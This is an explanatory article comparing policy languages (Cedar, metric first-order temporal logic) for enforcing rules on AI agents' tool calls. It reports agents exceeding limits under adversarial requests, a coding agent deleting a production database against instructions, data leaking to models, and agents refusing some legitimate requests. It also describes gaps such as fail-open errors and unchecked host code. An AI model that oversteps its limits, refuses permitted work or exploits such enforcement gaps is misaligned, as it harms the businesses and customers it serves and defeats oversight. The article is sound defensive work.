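# Policy languages for AI agents: Cedar, first-order temporal logic and GDPR predicates compared

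## What a rule for an AI agent has to express

A policy language for AI agents is a formal notation for rules about what an agent may do. People write these rules separately from the agent's code and instructions, and a separate program, the policy engine, applies them to each action the agent proposes. Much of the field grew out of access control, the part of computer security that determines who may open which file or use which service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, one such language, and now uses it to govern agents on its cloud platform. Other candidates come from logic. Researchers in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, translated parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, into formulas years before companies began using language models to handle refunds and mailing lists. In 2026 AWS combined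 the two traditions in a language called Dogwood.

These languages differ in which rules they can express and in how much software can verify about a policy before deployment. Software can usually verify less about policies written in the more expressive languages.

### The agent and the policy engine

The AWS engineer Brooker (2026), in *Agent Safety is a Box*, defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the loop into steps. The model, a large language model, writes text. A runtime program searches this text for a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, such as `issue_refund(customer: Ana, amount: 80)`. A tool runner executes the call, and the runtime adds the result to the text that the model receives next. Nothing outside the model changes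 until the tool runner acts, so the natural place for a check is just before execution.

The policy engine sits between the agent and its tools. On AWS's platform, a gateway in that position blocks every call that no policy permits, according to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*. Brooker explains that the agent cannot bypass the gateway because network controls stop it from sending traffic anywhere else.

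The decisions of an engine of this kind are only as reliable as its inputs. In a discount rule that AWS uses as an example, the customer's tier comes from an identity token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) checks calls only against facts from real tool results and from what the user wrote, so a model's statement that "I have verified Ana's identity" does not count as verification.

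The easy alternative is to put the rules in the model's prompt and ask it to comply. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and blames it for an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) argues that this approach is weak because the same model that reads untrusted text also has to enforce its own limits. An instruction hidden in the text can therefore both misdirect the agent and stop it from enforcing those limits.

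Putting a policy in an agent's prompt does not reliably enforce it under pressure. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with generated requests meant to draw an agent into breaking a policy with a tool it was allowed to use, for example by exceeding a limit on transfers. Claude Sonnet 5 executed a violating call in over 98% of these episodes when it had not seen the policy, and in 13–15% when the policy was in its prompt. With the policy in its prompt, it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Because the requests aimed at violations, these are not error rates for ordinary traffic.

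Moving the check outside the agent does not solve this if the checker is another language model. The guard model that Shang and colleagues trained still let violations through in about 8% of the hostile episodes. They trained it for companies whose policies exist only as prose, and they note that complete executable checks, where available, can enforce the policies directly. Policy languages are designed for writing such checks. Millstone and colleagues tested a boundary outside the agent, built around Cedar, in 3,621 trials. The rate at which protected data leaked or a forbidden action went through was 57.6% for prompted agents and 0.2% with the boundary. Agents with the boundary also fulfilled fewer requests, 60.9% against 79.1%, but they completed a larger share of work both usefully and safely.

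### Six rules for one agent

Take a customer-service agent at an online retailer. It can check a customer's identity, issue refunds, send email, look up customer records, erase them, and read and write company files. The retailer wants six rules to hold:

1. No single refund exceeds $500.
2. A refund needs an identity check of the same customer in the previous 15 minutes.
3. Refunds in any 24 hours total at most $5,000.
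4. A customer's data is used for marketing only if that customer consented to that purpose and has not withdrawn.
5. After an erasure request the data is erased within 30 days.
6. Nothing derived from a confidential file, through any number of copies, is sent outside the company.

Rules 1 to 3 closely resemble rules for a retail bank's agent in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. All six rules concern actions and data that a computer can record, but many real instructions do not. AWS's example is a rule that agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest. This rule contains no condition on any action or field, so it belongs in training and evaluation.

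**Rule 1** needs only the request, because the engine just compares the amount in the proposed call with 500. The rule is stateless, meaning that the engine can decide it from the current request and the data supplied with it, without looking at what happened before. An $80 refund passes every time, whatever the agent has already done.

**Rule 2**, the identity check, needs a record of the past. An event is a recorded fact with data attached, such as a refund of $80 to Ana at 10:05. A trace is the time-ordered list of events so far. Here is a short one:

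| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | identity_check(Ana, passed) |
| 10:05 | refund(Ana, $80) |
| 10:09 | refund(Ben, $40) |

Ana's refund complies, but Ben's does not, because the identity check nine minutes before it was Ana's. A rule written in a language that could express only "some check came before this refund" would allow Ben's refund. To match the customer in one event with the customer in another, a language needs three devices from logic.

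A predicate is a named condition on data that is true or false. For example, consent(Ana, marketing) is true if Ana has agreed to marketing. A quantifier, such as "for every customer" or "there is a customer", ranges over data values. A temporal operator, such as "once in the previous 15 minutes", is a connective that expresses order in time. Together, they state rule 2 exactly: for every customer *c* and every amount *a*, if refund(*c*, *a*) happens now, then identity_check(*c*, passed) happened once in the previous 15 minutes. Because *c* appears in both predicates, the check and the refund must concern the same customer, which rules out Ben's refund. The survey *Runtime verification* describes checking traces against formulas with quantifiers over data as drastically harder than checking formulas without them. Metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), which combines predicates, quantifiers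 and temporal operators with time windows, has a formal syntax for such rules.

**Rule 3**, the daily cap, requires the engine to add up amounts across many events. Eleven refunds of $500 each satisfy rule 1, but together they come to $5,500, and no pair of events in the trace shows the breach. Researchers first used MFOTL without sums. *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2015) extended the logic with operators modelled on those of database query languages. A formal version of the rule must also settle whether refunds that the engine blocked or that failed count towards the total. AWS advises policy authors to specify whether they mean attempts or outcomes, and treats a cap as covering attempts if they don't.

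A developer can avoid the need for history in the policy by having other code compute the day's total and attach it to each request. The policy then only compares two numbers, so it is stateless. But whether the cap holds now depends on that other code, and analyzing the policy won't reveal mistakes there.

**Rule 4**, on consent, needs the temporal operator "since", which is separate from the "once" used for rule 2. Suppose Ana consents to marketing in January, withdraws in March and consents again in June. The condition "Ana consented at some time in the past" would wrongly allow a mailing in April, and "Ana consented and never withdrew" would wrongly forbid one in July. The correct condition is that Ana consented at some time and has not withdrawn *since* then. *Monitoring the GDPR*, by Arfelt, Basin and Debois, uses this pattern for the GDPR's right to withdraw consent.

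**Rule 5**, on erasure, is different because an engine that can only allow or deny actions cannot enforce it. If Ana asks for erasure and the agent does nothing for a month, it breaks the rule without making a tool call. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, separates provisions, which an enforcer can uphold by reacting to the current action, from obligations, which depend on future behaviour and may require the enforcer to act unprompted. Its example system classifies actions by what the enforcer can do about them. The enforcer can prevent a use of data and cause a deletion, but it can only observe that a customer has given consent. For rule 5, the enforcer must be able to cause the deletion, and it needs a clock because the deadline may arrive on a day when nothing else happens.

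**Rule 6**, on confidential files, needs a recursive definition, which is one that refers to itself. Suppose the agent summarises a confidential file, pastes the summary into a spreadsheet and emails a chart made from the spreadsheet. A rule that spells out each step can follow only a fixed number of copies. To cover any number, the rule can define a document as derived from the file if someone copied it from the file or from anything derived from the file.

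A cruder rule avoids recursion. Strands Box, an AWS program that confines agents on a developer's own machine, can block outbound web requests once an agent has read a file in a customer-data directory (Help Net Security, *Strands Box*, 2026). The rule doesn't check where the content of a request came from, so it blocks harmless requests along with harmful ones. A customer-service agent could hardly work under such a rule.

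### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort rules about traces by when a violation becomes visible. A safety property states that something bad never happens, and a liveness property states that something good eventually does. Leslie Lamport drew the distinction informally, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made it exact. According to *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026), a finite stretch of trace can definitely refute a safety property, whereas any finite trace can still be extended to satisfy a liveness property. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) uses an elevator as an example. The rule that the elevator comes to a floor only after someone has called it there is a safety property, because one uncalled arrival violates it. The rule that every call eventually brings the elevator is a liveness property, because the elevator may still come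 however long the passenger has waited.

Rules 1 to 4 are safety properties. Once an agent issues a $501 refund, for example, it has broken rule 1, and no later event can repair the breach. Rule 5 is also a safety property because it has a 30-day deadline, so data still in the database on day 31 proves a breach. Without the deadline, "the data is eventually erased" would be a liveness property, and no log, however long, could prove a breach. Even with the deadline, rule 5 can't be enforced by denying actions, because somebody or something has to erase the data.

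Whether Rule 6 is a safety property depends on what "derived" means. If it means that the trace records a chain of copies, Rule 6 is a safety property, because one outgoing email at the end of the chain shows the violation. A stricter reading would forbid the file from influencing anything that leaves the company. This reading concerns several possible runs, because it requires that outsiders would see the same thing if the file's contents were different. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes that monitors cannot in general enforce policies of this type. The difference between the readings also appears in practice. In the trials by Millstone and colleagues, four final answers contained an exact protected value that had never entered the agent's context, and in another trial the agent used the number of rows returned by a filtered query. Rule 6 speaks of copies, so it is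 fair to test a language on recorded copying.

### Checking a trace and comparing policies

The expressiveness of a language is the range of rules it can state. Its analysability is the range of questions about a policy that a machine can answer, over all possible requests or traces, before anyone uses the policy. Examples are whether the policy ever allows anything, whether two of its rules conflict, and whether a new version permits something that the old one refused.

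Such questions are easy to answer for rule 1. A sample refund policy that Brooker prints includes the condition that the amount is less than 500, while rule 1 forbids refunds above $500. Simple algebra shows that, across every request the agent could make, the two disagree only on a refund of exactly $500.

The same test can be applied to rule 2. One version permits a refund if the customer passed an identity check in the previous 15 minutes. Another permits it if the customer's *latest* check was in the previous 15 minutes and the customer passed it. Checking the morning's trace against both is routine, but it doesn't reveal the difference, because both versions permit Ana's refund and refuse Ben's. A year of real traffic could also fail to reveal it, until a customer passes a check at 10:00, fails a second one at 10:03 and asks for a refund at 10:05. The first version permits that refund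 and the second refuses it.

Going through a trace in this way is called monitoring, and it checks only that trace. Finding out whether the two versions ever disagree means considering every possible trace. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (2026) defines a policy as the set of traces that comply with it, so two policies disagree when some trace belongs to one set but not the other. Traces can have any length, any number of customers and any spacing of events. A search through them ends if it finds a disagreement, but if there is none, it can run forever without some cleverer method. A question is decidable if some algorithm always ends with the right answer, and for sufficiently rich policy languages, no algorithm does this for disagreement.

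Monitoring can stay manageable in the same languages. *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* (Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues, 2008) presents a monitor for MFOTL and proves that, under a restriction on the formulas, its memory use grows at most polynomially with the amount of data in the trace so far. A company can therefore check each refund correctly as it comes in, yet have no general way to determine what last week's policy edit changed.

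Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes AWS Greenlight as available in preview. The tool shows a team which recorded calls a proposed change would have blocked, and it uses automated reasoning to flag conflicting rules. Replaying recorded calls can only find problems with the kinds of calls already in the log. AWS built another language, Dogwood, for rules with conditions on past actions, which Cedar's automated analysis does not cover. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), that is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language and left Cedar unchanged.

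## Cedar: rules about one request at a time

Cedar policies are stateless rules, so the engine keeps no record of earlier requests. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language for web applications, which usually have to decide which user may edit which document. The language carries over easily to agents because a tool call has the same parts as a user's click. The designers wanted it to be rich enough for ordinary access rules but simple enough for software to analyse.

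### How Cedar decides a request

Every request has a principal (who is acting), an action, and a resource (what the action affects). It also has a context, which holds further facts such as the time or the network address. In AWS's sample policies for its agent platform, the principal is the user whose login token accompanies the call, each tool is an action, and the resource is the gateway. The tool's arguments are in the context under the name `input`.

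Principals and resources are entities, which are named objects with attributes, such as a customer with an email address. Entities can belong to groups, which can belong to larger groups, and Cedar's `in` operator tests membership through any number of levels. Cedar doesn't fetch this data, so the application has to supply the relevant entities and attributes with the request, according to Cedar's documentation for version 4.5.

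A policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`, then says which principals, actions and resources it covers, and may end with conditions. Rule 1, the $500 limit on a single refund, takes two policies:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500 };
```

Suppose the agent proposes an $80 refund to Ana. The action matches both policies. The first has no conditions, so the permit applies. The second forbids only refunds over $500, so the forbid does not apply. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit applies and no forbid does, so it allows this refund. If the agent proposes $600 instead, both policies apply, and Cedar denies the refund because a forbid always overrides a permit. A call to another tool, such as `erase_customer`, matches neither policy, so Cedar denies it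 because no permit covers it.

The order of the policies makes no difference. A single permit with the condition `context.input.amount <= 500` would give the same answers today. But if a colleague later added an unlimited permit for supervisors, they could issue refunds above the cap, which the forbid would prevent.

### Errors, schemas and the validator

If a faulty call omits the amount, Cedar has no number to compare with 500, so evaluating the forbid raises an error. As *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, Cedar ignores a policy that raises an error and decides by the others. The only other policy here is the permit, so Cedar allows the refund. In Cedar's collected design proposals, the developers reject one syntax change because it would make some existing forbid policies raise errors, and the system "could fail open". Writing the cap as a permit with a condition is safer when the amount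 is missing, although the forbid protects against a different mistake. The error then removes the only permit, so Cedar denies the call.

A schema reduces the risk. It lists the application's entity types and actions, and the data that each request must contain:

```
action issue_refund appliesTo {
  principal: [User],
  resource: [Gateway],
  context: { input: { customer: String, amount: Long } }
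};
```

Cedar's validator checks policies against the schema before anyone uses them. If the schema marked the amount as optional, the validator would reject the forbid policy until its author added a test that the amount is present. Cutler and colleagues proved that a validated policy cannot fail because of a wrong type or a missing attribute. Their proof assumes that the request fits the schema and that the supplied data includes every entity that the policy or the request mentions. Cedar doesn't use the schema when it decides a request, so the application has to ensure that both assumptions hold.

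The validator checks each policy once for every action and combination of entity types that the schema allows, which avoids false alarms. For example, a policy might cover both refunds and erasures but read the amount only after testing that the action is a refund. For erasures, which have no amount, the validator determines that the test is false and skips the rest of the condition, so it reports no error. It also warns if a policy's condition is false in every case, since such a policy can never apply.

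### From a policy to a formula

The validator cannot check whether two policies allow the same requests. For that, Cedar has a symbolic compiler, which translates policies into logical formulas. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver then determines whether any values make a formula true. The theories are rules about numbers, strings, sets and other kinds of data.

The translation starts from the types in the schema. A Cedar integer becomes a 64-bit number, a set becomes a finite set, and an entity becomes a small data structure that holds its identifier. The compiler then creates an unknown for each part of the request. In rule 1, the unknown amount is *a*. Attributes and group memberships become unknown functions, and the compiler at first assumes only that their types match the schema. Together, the unknowns stand for every request and every set of application data that the schema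 allows.

Next, the compiler translates the conditions. The expression `context.input.amount > 500` becomes *a* > 500. For refund calls, Cedar's way of combining permits and forbids then gives:

allowed = true and not (*a* > 500)

This is the same as *a* ≤ 500. Each translated expression can also take a special "error" value, so the formula reproduces how Cedar skips policies that fail.

Group membership is harder. No real data satisfies the condition "team A is in team B, and team B is in team A", because Cedar does not allow cycles in group membership. Without constraints on the membership function, however, a solver will treat such a cycle as possible and report a problem that cannot occur. Adding the rules that no team is its own ancestor and that an ancestor's ancestors are also ancestors would exclude these cycles, but both rules apply to every team, so they need quantifiers. Cutler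 and colleagues note that quantifiers make the problem undecidable, and that the solver may then time out or return "unknown".

A policy can refer to only a finite number of entities, so the compiler avoids the quantifiers by stating the two facts for those entities alone, which in this example are A and B. The contradiction still follows. Since B is an ancestor of A, all of B's ancestors are ancestors of A. A is one of B's ancestors, so A would be its own ancestor, which the other fact rules out.

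The translation is decidable because it contains no quantifiers and uses only theories for which a solver can always reach an answer. *Cedar*, a set of slides on the language by Torlak (2024), lists these theories as uninterpreted functions, bit vectors, strings, algebraic datatypes and finite sets. The translation is also sound because the unknowns cover every well-formed request and all well-formed data, so if the solver finds no difference between two policies, none exists. It is also complete, meaning that any difference the solver finds is real. Completeness requires the facts about ancestors, which exclude solutions that no actual data could produce.

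Cedar's designers have to refuse some features to keep these properties. Two contributors who go by their GitHub names, apg and khieta (2024), proposed adding dates and times made up of a year, a month, a day and so on. A reviewer answered that Cedar's analysis could not handle the proposal. Cedar lets policy authors put values of any type into a set, and stating that every date in a set is valid takes a quantifier. Cedar later gained date operators, and one of AWS's sample policies uses them to block refunds more than 90 days after the order. Another Cedar proposal, *Add basic all? and any? operators*, would let a policy test whether all members of a set meet a simple condition, such as whether every network address is in a given range. It excludes the membership test `in` because analysing that would take a lot of computation.

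Cedar also has no loops, and its policies cannot change stored data. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives speed and ease of understanding as the reasons for these limits. Both limits also make policies easier to analyse. Rego, a policy language based on Datalog, allows recursive rules. No algorithm can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent, and Cutler and colleagues cite this as one reason an analyser for Rego would be hard to build.

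### Comparing an old policy with a new one

AWS gives the example of an agent that applies bulk discounts. The old policy allows a discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. The new policy blocks limited-edition orders only if they also exceed 200 items. Because the edit adds a condition, a reader could easily take it for a restriction. Let *q* be the number of items, and let *L* mean that the order includes a limited-edition product:

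old = (*q* ≥ 50) and not *L*

new = (*q* ≥ 50) and not (*L* and *q* > 200)

To check whether the new policy allows anything the old one denied, the analyser has the solver search for values that make "new" true and "old" false. If *q* is at least 50, the old policy denies the discount only when *L* is true. When *L* is true, the new policy allows the discount only if *q* is at most 200. The solutions are therefore limited-edition orders of 50 to 200 items, such as the order of 73 that AWS mentions. The opposite search, for orders that the old policy allowed and the new one denies, has no solution. The analyser therefore reports the new policy as "more permissive".

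Developers have been able to run such comparisons since June 2025, when AWS released Cedar Analysis as open-source software. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes its two parts, the symbolic compiler and a command-line tool. For each action, the tool reports whether two sets of policies are equivalent, whether one is more permissive, or whether each allows something the other denies. It also searches a single set for permits that can never apply, permits that another policy makes pointless, and actions the set always denies. In AWS's demonstration, a developer splits one photo-sharing policy into three for readability. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because a new forbid on private photos also blocks their owners.

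Parts of Cedar come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Cutler and colleagues used it to prove that Cedar denies requests by default, that forbid policies override permit policies and that the validator's guarantee holds. In 2024, they proved the soundness and completeness of the SMT translation only on paper, but the 2025 release includes Lean proofs of both.

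These proofs do not cover the code of the production engine, which is a separate program written in Rust. The developers test it heavily by running it and the Lean version on the same random inputs and comparing the answers. Torlak counts six bugs found through failed proof attempts and 26 found through random testing.

### Speed in the 2024 tests

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, a language for permissions that follow from relationships such as ownership. They wrote the same rules in all three languages for three applications: one modelled on Google Drive, one modelled on GitHub, and a small to-do list. For each data size, they generated 200 random sets of application data and 500 requests per set. They ran the tests on one Amazon cloud server with Cedar 3.0.1 and timed only the decision, with all data already in memory. The table gives the ratios of median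 times, averaged over all data sizes.

| Application (2024 figures) | Cedar's speed relative to OpenFGA | Cedar's speed relative to Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Google Drive model | 28.7 times | 60.4 times |
| GitHub model | 34.4 times | 80.8 times |
| To-do list | 35.2 times | 42.8 times |

In the Google Drive model, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds as the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders each grew from 5 to 50, while Rego's rose from 76 to 676 microseconds. All three applications depend on groups within groups, which favours Cedar because it has a built-in operator for them, whereas the Rego policies had to implement the search. The comparison with OpenFGA also used a data store that OpenFGA's developers intend mainly for debugging. The differences hardly matter for agents, because even Rego's slowest median here is under a millisecond and a language model takes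 far longer to produce a tool call.

Analyzing policies takes longer than deciding a request but is still quick. In the same paper, checking whether a rewritten set of policies was equivalent to the original took about 45 to 134 milliseconds, so a team could run the check every time someone edits a policy.

### History supplied as attributes

For rules 2 to 4, which depend on the past, Cedar needs the workaround already described for the daily cap. The program that builds the requests, called the host here, keeps the history and adds a summary to each request:

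```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"issue_refund", resource)
unless {
  context.session has minutesSinceCheck &&
  context.session.minutesSinceCheck <= 15 &&
  context.session.refundedLast24h + context.input.amount <= 5000
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_marketing", resource)
unless { context.session.marketingConsent };
```

If Ana passed an identity check five minutes ago, the host sends 5 as `minutesSinceCheck`. If a customer has never passed one, the host leaves the attribute out, the `has` test is false, and the forbid blocks the refund. Without the `has` test, the missing attribute would raise an error, Cedar would skip the forbid, and customers who had never passed a check would get refunds.

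Much of each rule is in the host's code rather than in the policy. For rule 2, the host must report the latest check of the customer receiving the refund. If it reports the latest check of any customer, Ben gets a refund based on Ana's check. For rule 4, the host must clear the consent flag when Ana withdraws consent and set it again if she changes her mind.

For rule 3, the host must also handle calls that arrive together. Suppose refunds so far total $4,700 and the agent proposes two more of $300 each at the same moment. If the host sends the $4,700 figure with both requests, Cedar allows both and the total reaches $5,300. The formal model of Millstone and colleagues guards against this by requiring the system to make such decisions one at a time, each against a settled record of the past.

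Cedar Analysis cannot check any of this code. The previous section gave two versions of rule 2 that disagree when a customer passes one check and then fails another. Both versions could use the Cedar text above unchanged and differ only in how the host computes `minutesSinceCheck`, so the analyser would correctly report their policies as equivalent. It can also report differences that never matter in practice. For example, it treats the running total as any 64-bit number, so it may report a difference between two policies that disagree only when past refunds add up to a negative amount.

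In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) built a system of this kind for an agent that works with medical records. One of their rules limits each session to a single patient. The Cedar policy forbids a call if the attribute `current_call_patient_mismatch` is true. The host code computes this attribute by extracting the patient from the call and comparing it with the first patient in the session. Mondl and colleagues describe Cedar as "stateless by design" and list conditions on the order of actions as future work.

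Rule 6, on confidential files, can use Cedar's groups. If the host records each copy as a member of the document it came from, the `in` operator follows the chain through any number of copies. But the host has to notice every copy, and because Cedar bans circular groups, it can't record both links when two documents borrow from each other. Cedar still can't enforce Rule 5, on erasure, because it only allows or denies calls.

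### Cedar in a test with agents

Millstone and colleagues' trials of a Cedar-based boundary, described earlier, used four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents worked on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track tasks and support requests. The main comparison was between agents with six data-handling rules in their prompt and the same agents with the boundary added. The share of trials with a "trace failure" fell from 57.6% to 0.2% with the boundary. A trace failure meant that protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

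The prompt rules mainly changed what the agents wrote. Exact protected values appeared in 3.7% of final answers with the rules and 27.5% without them. But protected data still reached the model in 52.1% of trials with the rules, compared with 55.1% without them and none with the boundary in place.

Much of this protection comes from what the researchers added to Cedar. Annotations on the Cedar policies instruct a proxy to do more than allow or deny. It can narrow a database query, drop records or fields from the reply, mask values, remove fields from an update, or hold a call for a decision by a person. The researchers measured the effect of adding these controls in stages, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the prompt rules:

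| Controls in force | Trials without a trace failure |
|---|---|
| Prompt rules only | 38.1% |
| Allowing or denying calls, narrowing queries, filtering records | 46.7% |
| The above, plus removing fields | 69.4% |
| The above, plus masking values and limiting updates | 88.6% |
| The above, plus masking patterns in free text | 100% |

Even the first stage includes more than Cedar's own decisions, so the study doesn't show what Cedar would achieve alone. It does suggest that allowing or denying whole calls would leave most of the problem unsolved in this kind of work, because a permitted record often contains a field the agent should not see.

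The headline figures count every trial equally, although some of the 35 scenarios had many more trials than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave each scenario equal weight, the reduction in trace failures was 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. The researchers work at Redpanda Data and tested a simplified version of the company's product.

Agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the boundary, partly because of the choice of tasks. Of the 71 tasks, ten were requests for something the policy denies and two were for something it puts on hold. Agents behind the boundary completed none of these twelve. They succeeded 90% of the time on the five tasks in which every call should pass unchanged, but five tasks are too few to estimate how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work. With the boundary, the share of trials that were both useful and safe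 rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

The study did not test rules about history or running totals, so it offers no evidence on rules 2 and 3. The released software also doesn't run Cedar Analysis. Even if it did, the analyser would cover only the permits and forbids, not the masking and filtering that the system relied heavily on.

### Translating written rules into Cedar

Most companies write their rules in prose, and several groups now use language models to translate them into Cedar. On AWS's agent platform, a model writes the policies, and software generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools. The validator then checks the policies against the schema, and Cedar Analysis looks for logical errors. One of AWS's examples is a refund policy that requires a customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, where the author meant "or". The analyser detects that the policy can never apply,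 and the model tries again. These checks find policies that make no sense under any reading, but they would miss a limit of $5,000 where the prose says $500, because either limit makes a sensible policy.

Mondl and colleagues add a second language model that judges whether each policy matches the original text. They tested their system on 88 rules that other researchers had written for the medical-records agent. Those researchers had also coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent through their Cedar policies. One set of 49 runs used prompts designed to cause violations. None of these runs broke the 23 hand-coded rules, but the Cedar policies blocked 42 of the runs.

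This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Cedar policies blocked between 94% and 100% of runs in which the agent tried to change a record, including runs on the benchmark's ordinary tasks. A policy that denied every change would have scored 100%. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the written policy their system enforces, but not how much work the agent can still do. Some of their Cedar rules also came from the earlier researchers' program code rather than the written policy.

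*AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of the analyser by giving it a target to compare the policy with. Before a model writes the policy, the system builds this target from small pieces, each of which a person or another model reviews. The target consists of floors, which are requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which limit what it may allow. The analyser then compares each draft with the target. If the draft allows too much, the system tells the model to tighten it and gives an example of a request that should have been denied. If the draft allows too little, the system tells the model to loosen it.

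With ready-made targets, this process produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in the researchers' benchmark. A harder test used 200 written requirements, each with a correct policy for comparison. The system produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 for the same model without the process. Of the system's 22 failures, three were runs that did not finish. In the other 19, the policy passed every check against its target, but the target was wrong.

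Errors of that kind can start with the schema. In one example, band members may download their own band's album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", any member of any band can download it. No later check can detect the mistake, so a reviewer has to catch it by reading the schema. In the main experiments that reviewer was a language model, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with human reviewers.

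Vatsa and colleagues' system applies its weakest check to rules that depend on history. For a limit on how often something may happen, it confirms only that the policy mentions a counter and a threshold. Code outside Cedar determines whether the counter counts the right events.

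## Metric first-order temporal logic: rules about a history

Cedar can apply a rule about the past only if another program summarizes past events as attributes, and Cedar's analysis does not catch mistakes in that program. In metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL), the rule itself defines which past events matter. A program called a monitor reads events as they happen, or from a saved log, and reports each violation. The retailer's developers don't have to write a counter or flag for each rule, but they still have to record every relevant event correctly.

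### Order, time and data

The logic has three layers: order, measured time and data. Rule 2 needs all three because it requires an identity check of the same customer in the 15 minutes (900 seconds) before a refund. In the trace below, times are in seconds and `verify` records a passed check. The trace omits refund amounts because they don't affect this rule.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | verify(Ana) |
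| 600 | refund(Ana) |
| 700 | refund(Ben) |
| 1,000 | refund(Ana) |

**Order.** Propositional temporal logic uses only whole statements, such as "a refund happens", each of which is true or false at each position in the trace. The best-known version is linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL's closest approximation to rule 2 is "refund implies once verify", meaning that some check came before the refund. All three refunds satisfy this formula. LTL could express rule 4, on consent, if the retailer kept a separate log for each customer, because that rule depends only on the order of one customer's consents and withdrawals.

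Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches a time window to each operator. The formula "refund implies once[0,900] verify" rejects Ana's second refund, which comes 1,000 seconds after the only check, but still accepts Ben's. With a separate log for each customer, MTL could express rules 2 and 5. Separate logs would not help with rule 3, because its daily total covers all customers.

**Data.** MFOTL replaces the whole statements with predicates and adds quantifiers, so one formula covers every customer in a shared log:

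```
for all c:
  refund(c) implies once[0,900] verify(c)
```

The formula must hold at every position in the trace. Only this version gives the right answer for all three refunds:

| Refund | Order only | Order and time | Order, time and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana at 600 | complies | complies | complies |
| Ben at 700 | complies | complies | violation |
| Ana at 1,000 | complies | violation | violation |

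Predicates also make rule 1 easy to write: for all *c* and *a*, refund(*c*, *a*) implies *a* ≤ 500.

### Syntax and truth conditions

*Monitoring the Internet Computer* (Basin, Dietiker and colleagues) builds formulas from predicates, equations, "not", "or", "there is" and four temporal operators, "previous", "next", "since" and "until". It adds operators for sums and counts, and a "let" construct for naming formulas. Everything else is an abbreviation. For example, "for all *c*, *f*" means that there is no *c* for which *f* is false.

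A formula is true or false at a position in the trace, for given values of its variables. Let *i* be the current position and *t(i)* its timestamp. A window *I* is a range of elapsed times, such as [0,900].

| Formula | True at position *i* if |
|---|---|
| previous[*I*] *f* | there is a position *i* − 1, *f* is true there, and the time between the two positions is in *I* |
| once[*I*] *f* | *f* is true at some position *j* ≤ *i*, and *t(i)* − *t(j)* is in *I* |
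| *f* since[*I*] *g* | *g* is true at some position *j* ≤ *i*, *t(i)* − *t(j)* is in *I*, and *f* is true at every position after *j*, up to and including *i* |
| eventually[*I*] *f* | *f* is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, and *t(j)* − *t(i)* is in *I* |
| *f* until[*I*] *g* | *g* is true at some position *j* ≥ *i*, *t(j)* − *t(i)* is in *I*, and *f* is true at every position from *i* up to, but not including, *j* |

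"Once *f*" is short for "true since *f*", and "eventually *f*" for "true until *f*". An operator without a window places no limit on the elapsed time.

At 600 seconds in the example, *c* is Ana. The check at time 0 is 600 seconds old, so "once[0,900] verify(Ana)" is true and the refund complies. At 700, *c* is Ben, and no position contains verify(Ben). At 1,000, the only verify(Ana) is 1,000 seconds old, which is outside the 900-second window.

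A window that starts at 0 includes the current position, and one position can hold several events without recording their order. If the log puts Ana's check and her refund at the same position, the formula accepts the refund even if the check came second.

### Writing the other rules

Rule 4 uses "since". Here `consent` and `withdraw` refer to marketing:

```
for all c:
  marketing_use(c) implies (not withdraw(c) since consent(c))
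```

Basin and colleagues use the same pattern in their study of the Internet Computer, a blockchain platform, to track which machines belong to which group. A machine belongs to a group if an operator added it and has not removed it since.

Rule 5, on erasure, refers to the future:

```
for all c:
  erase_request(c) implies eventually[0,30 days] erase(c)
```

Without the 30-day limit, this would be a liveness property, and a monitor could never detect a violation. Some formulas without time limits can still be monitored. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor can detect every violation of an MTL formula if each "until" without a time limit lies inside an odd number of negations.

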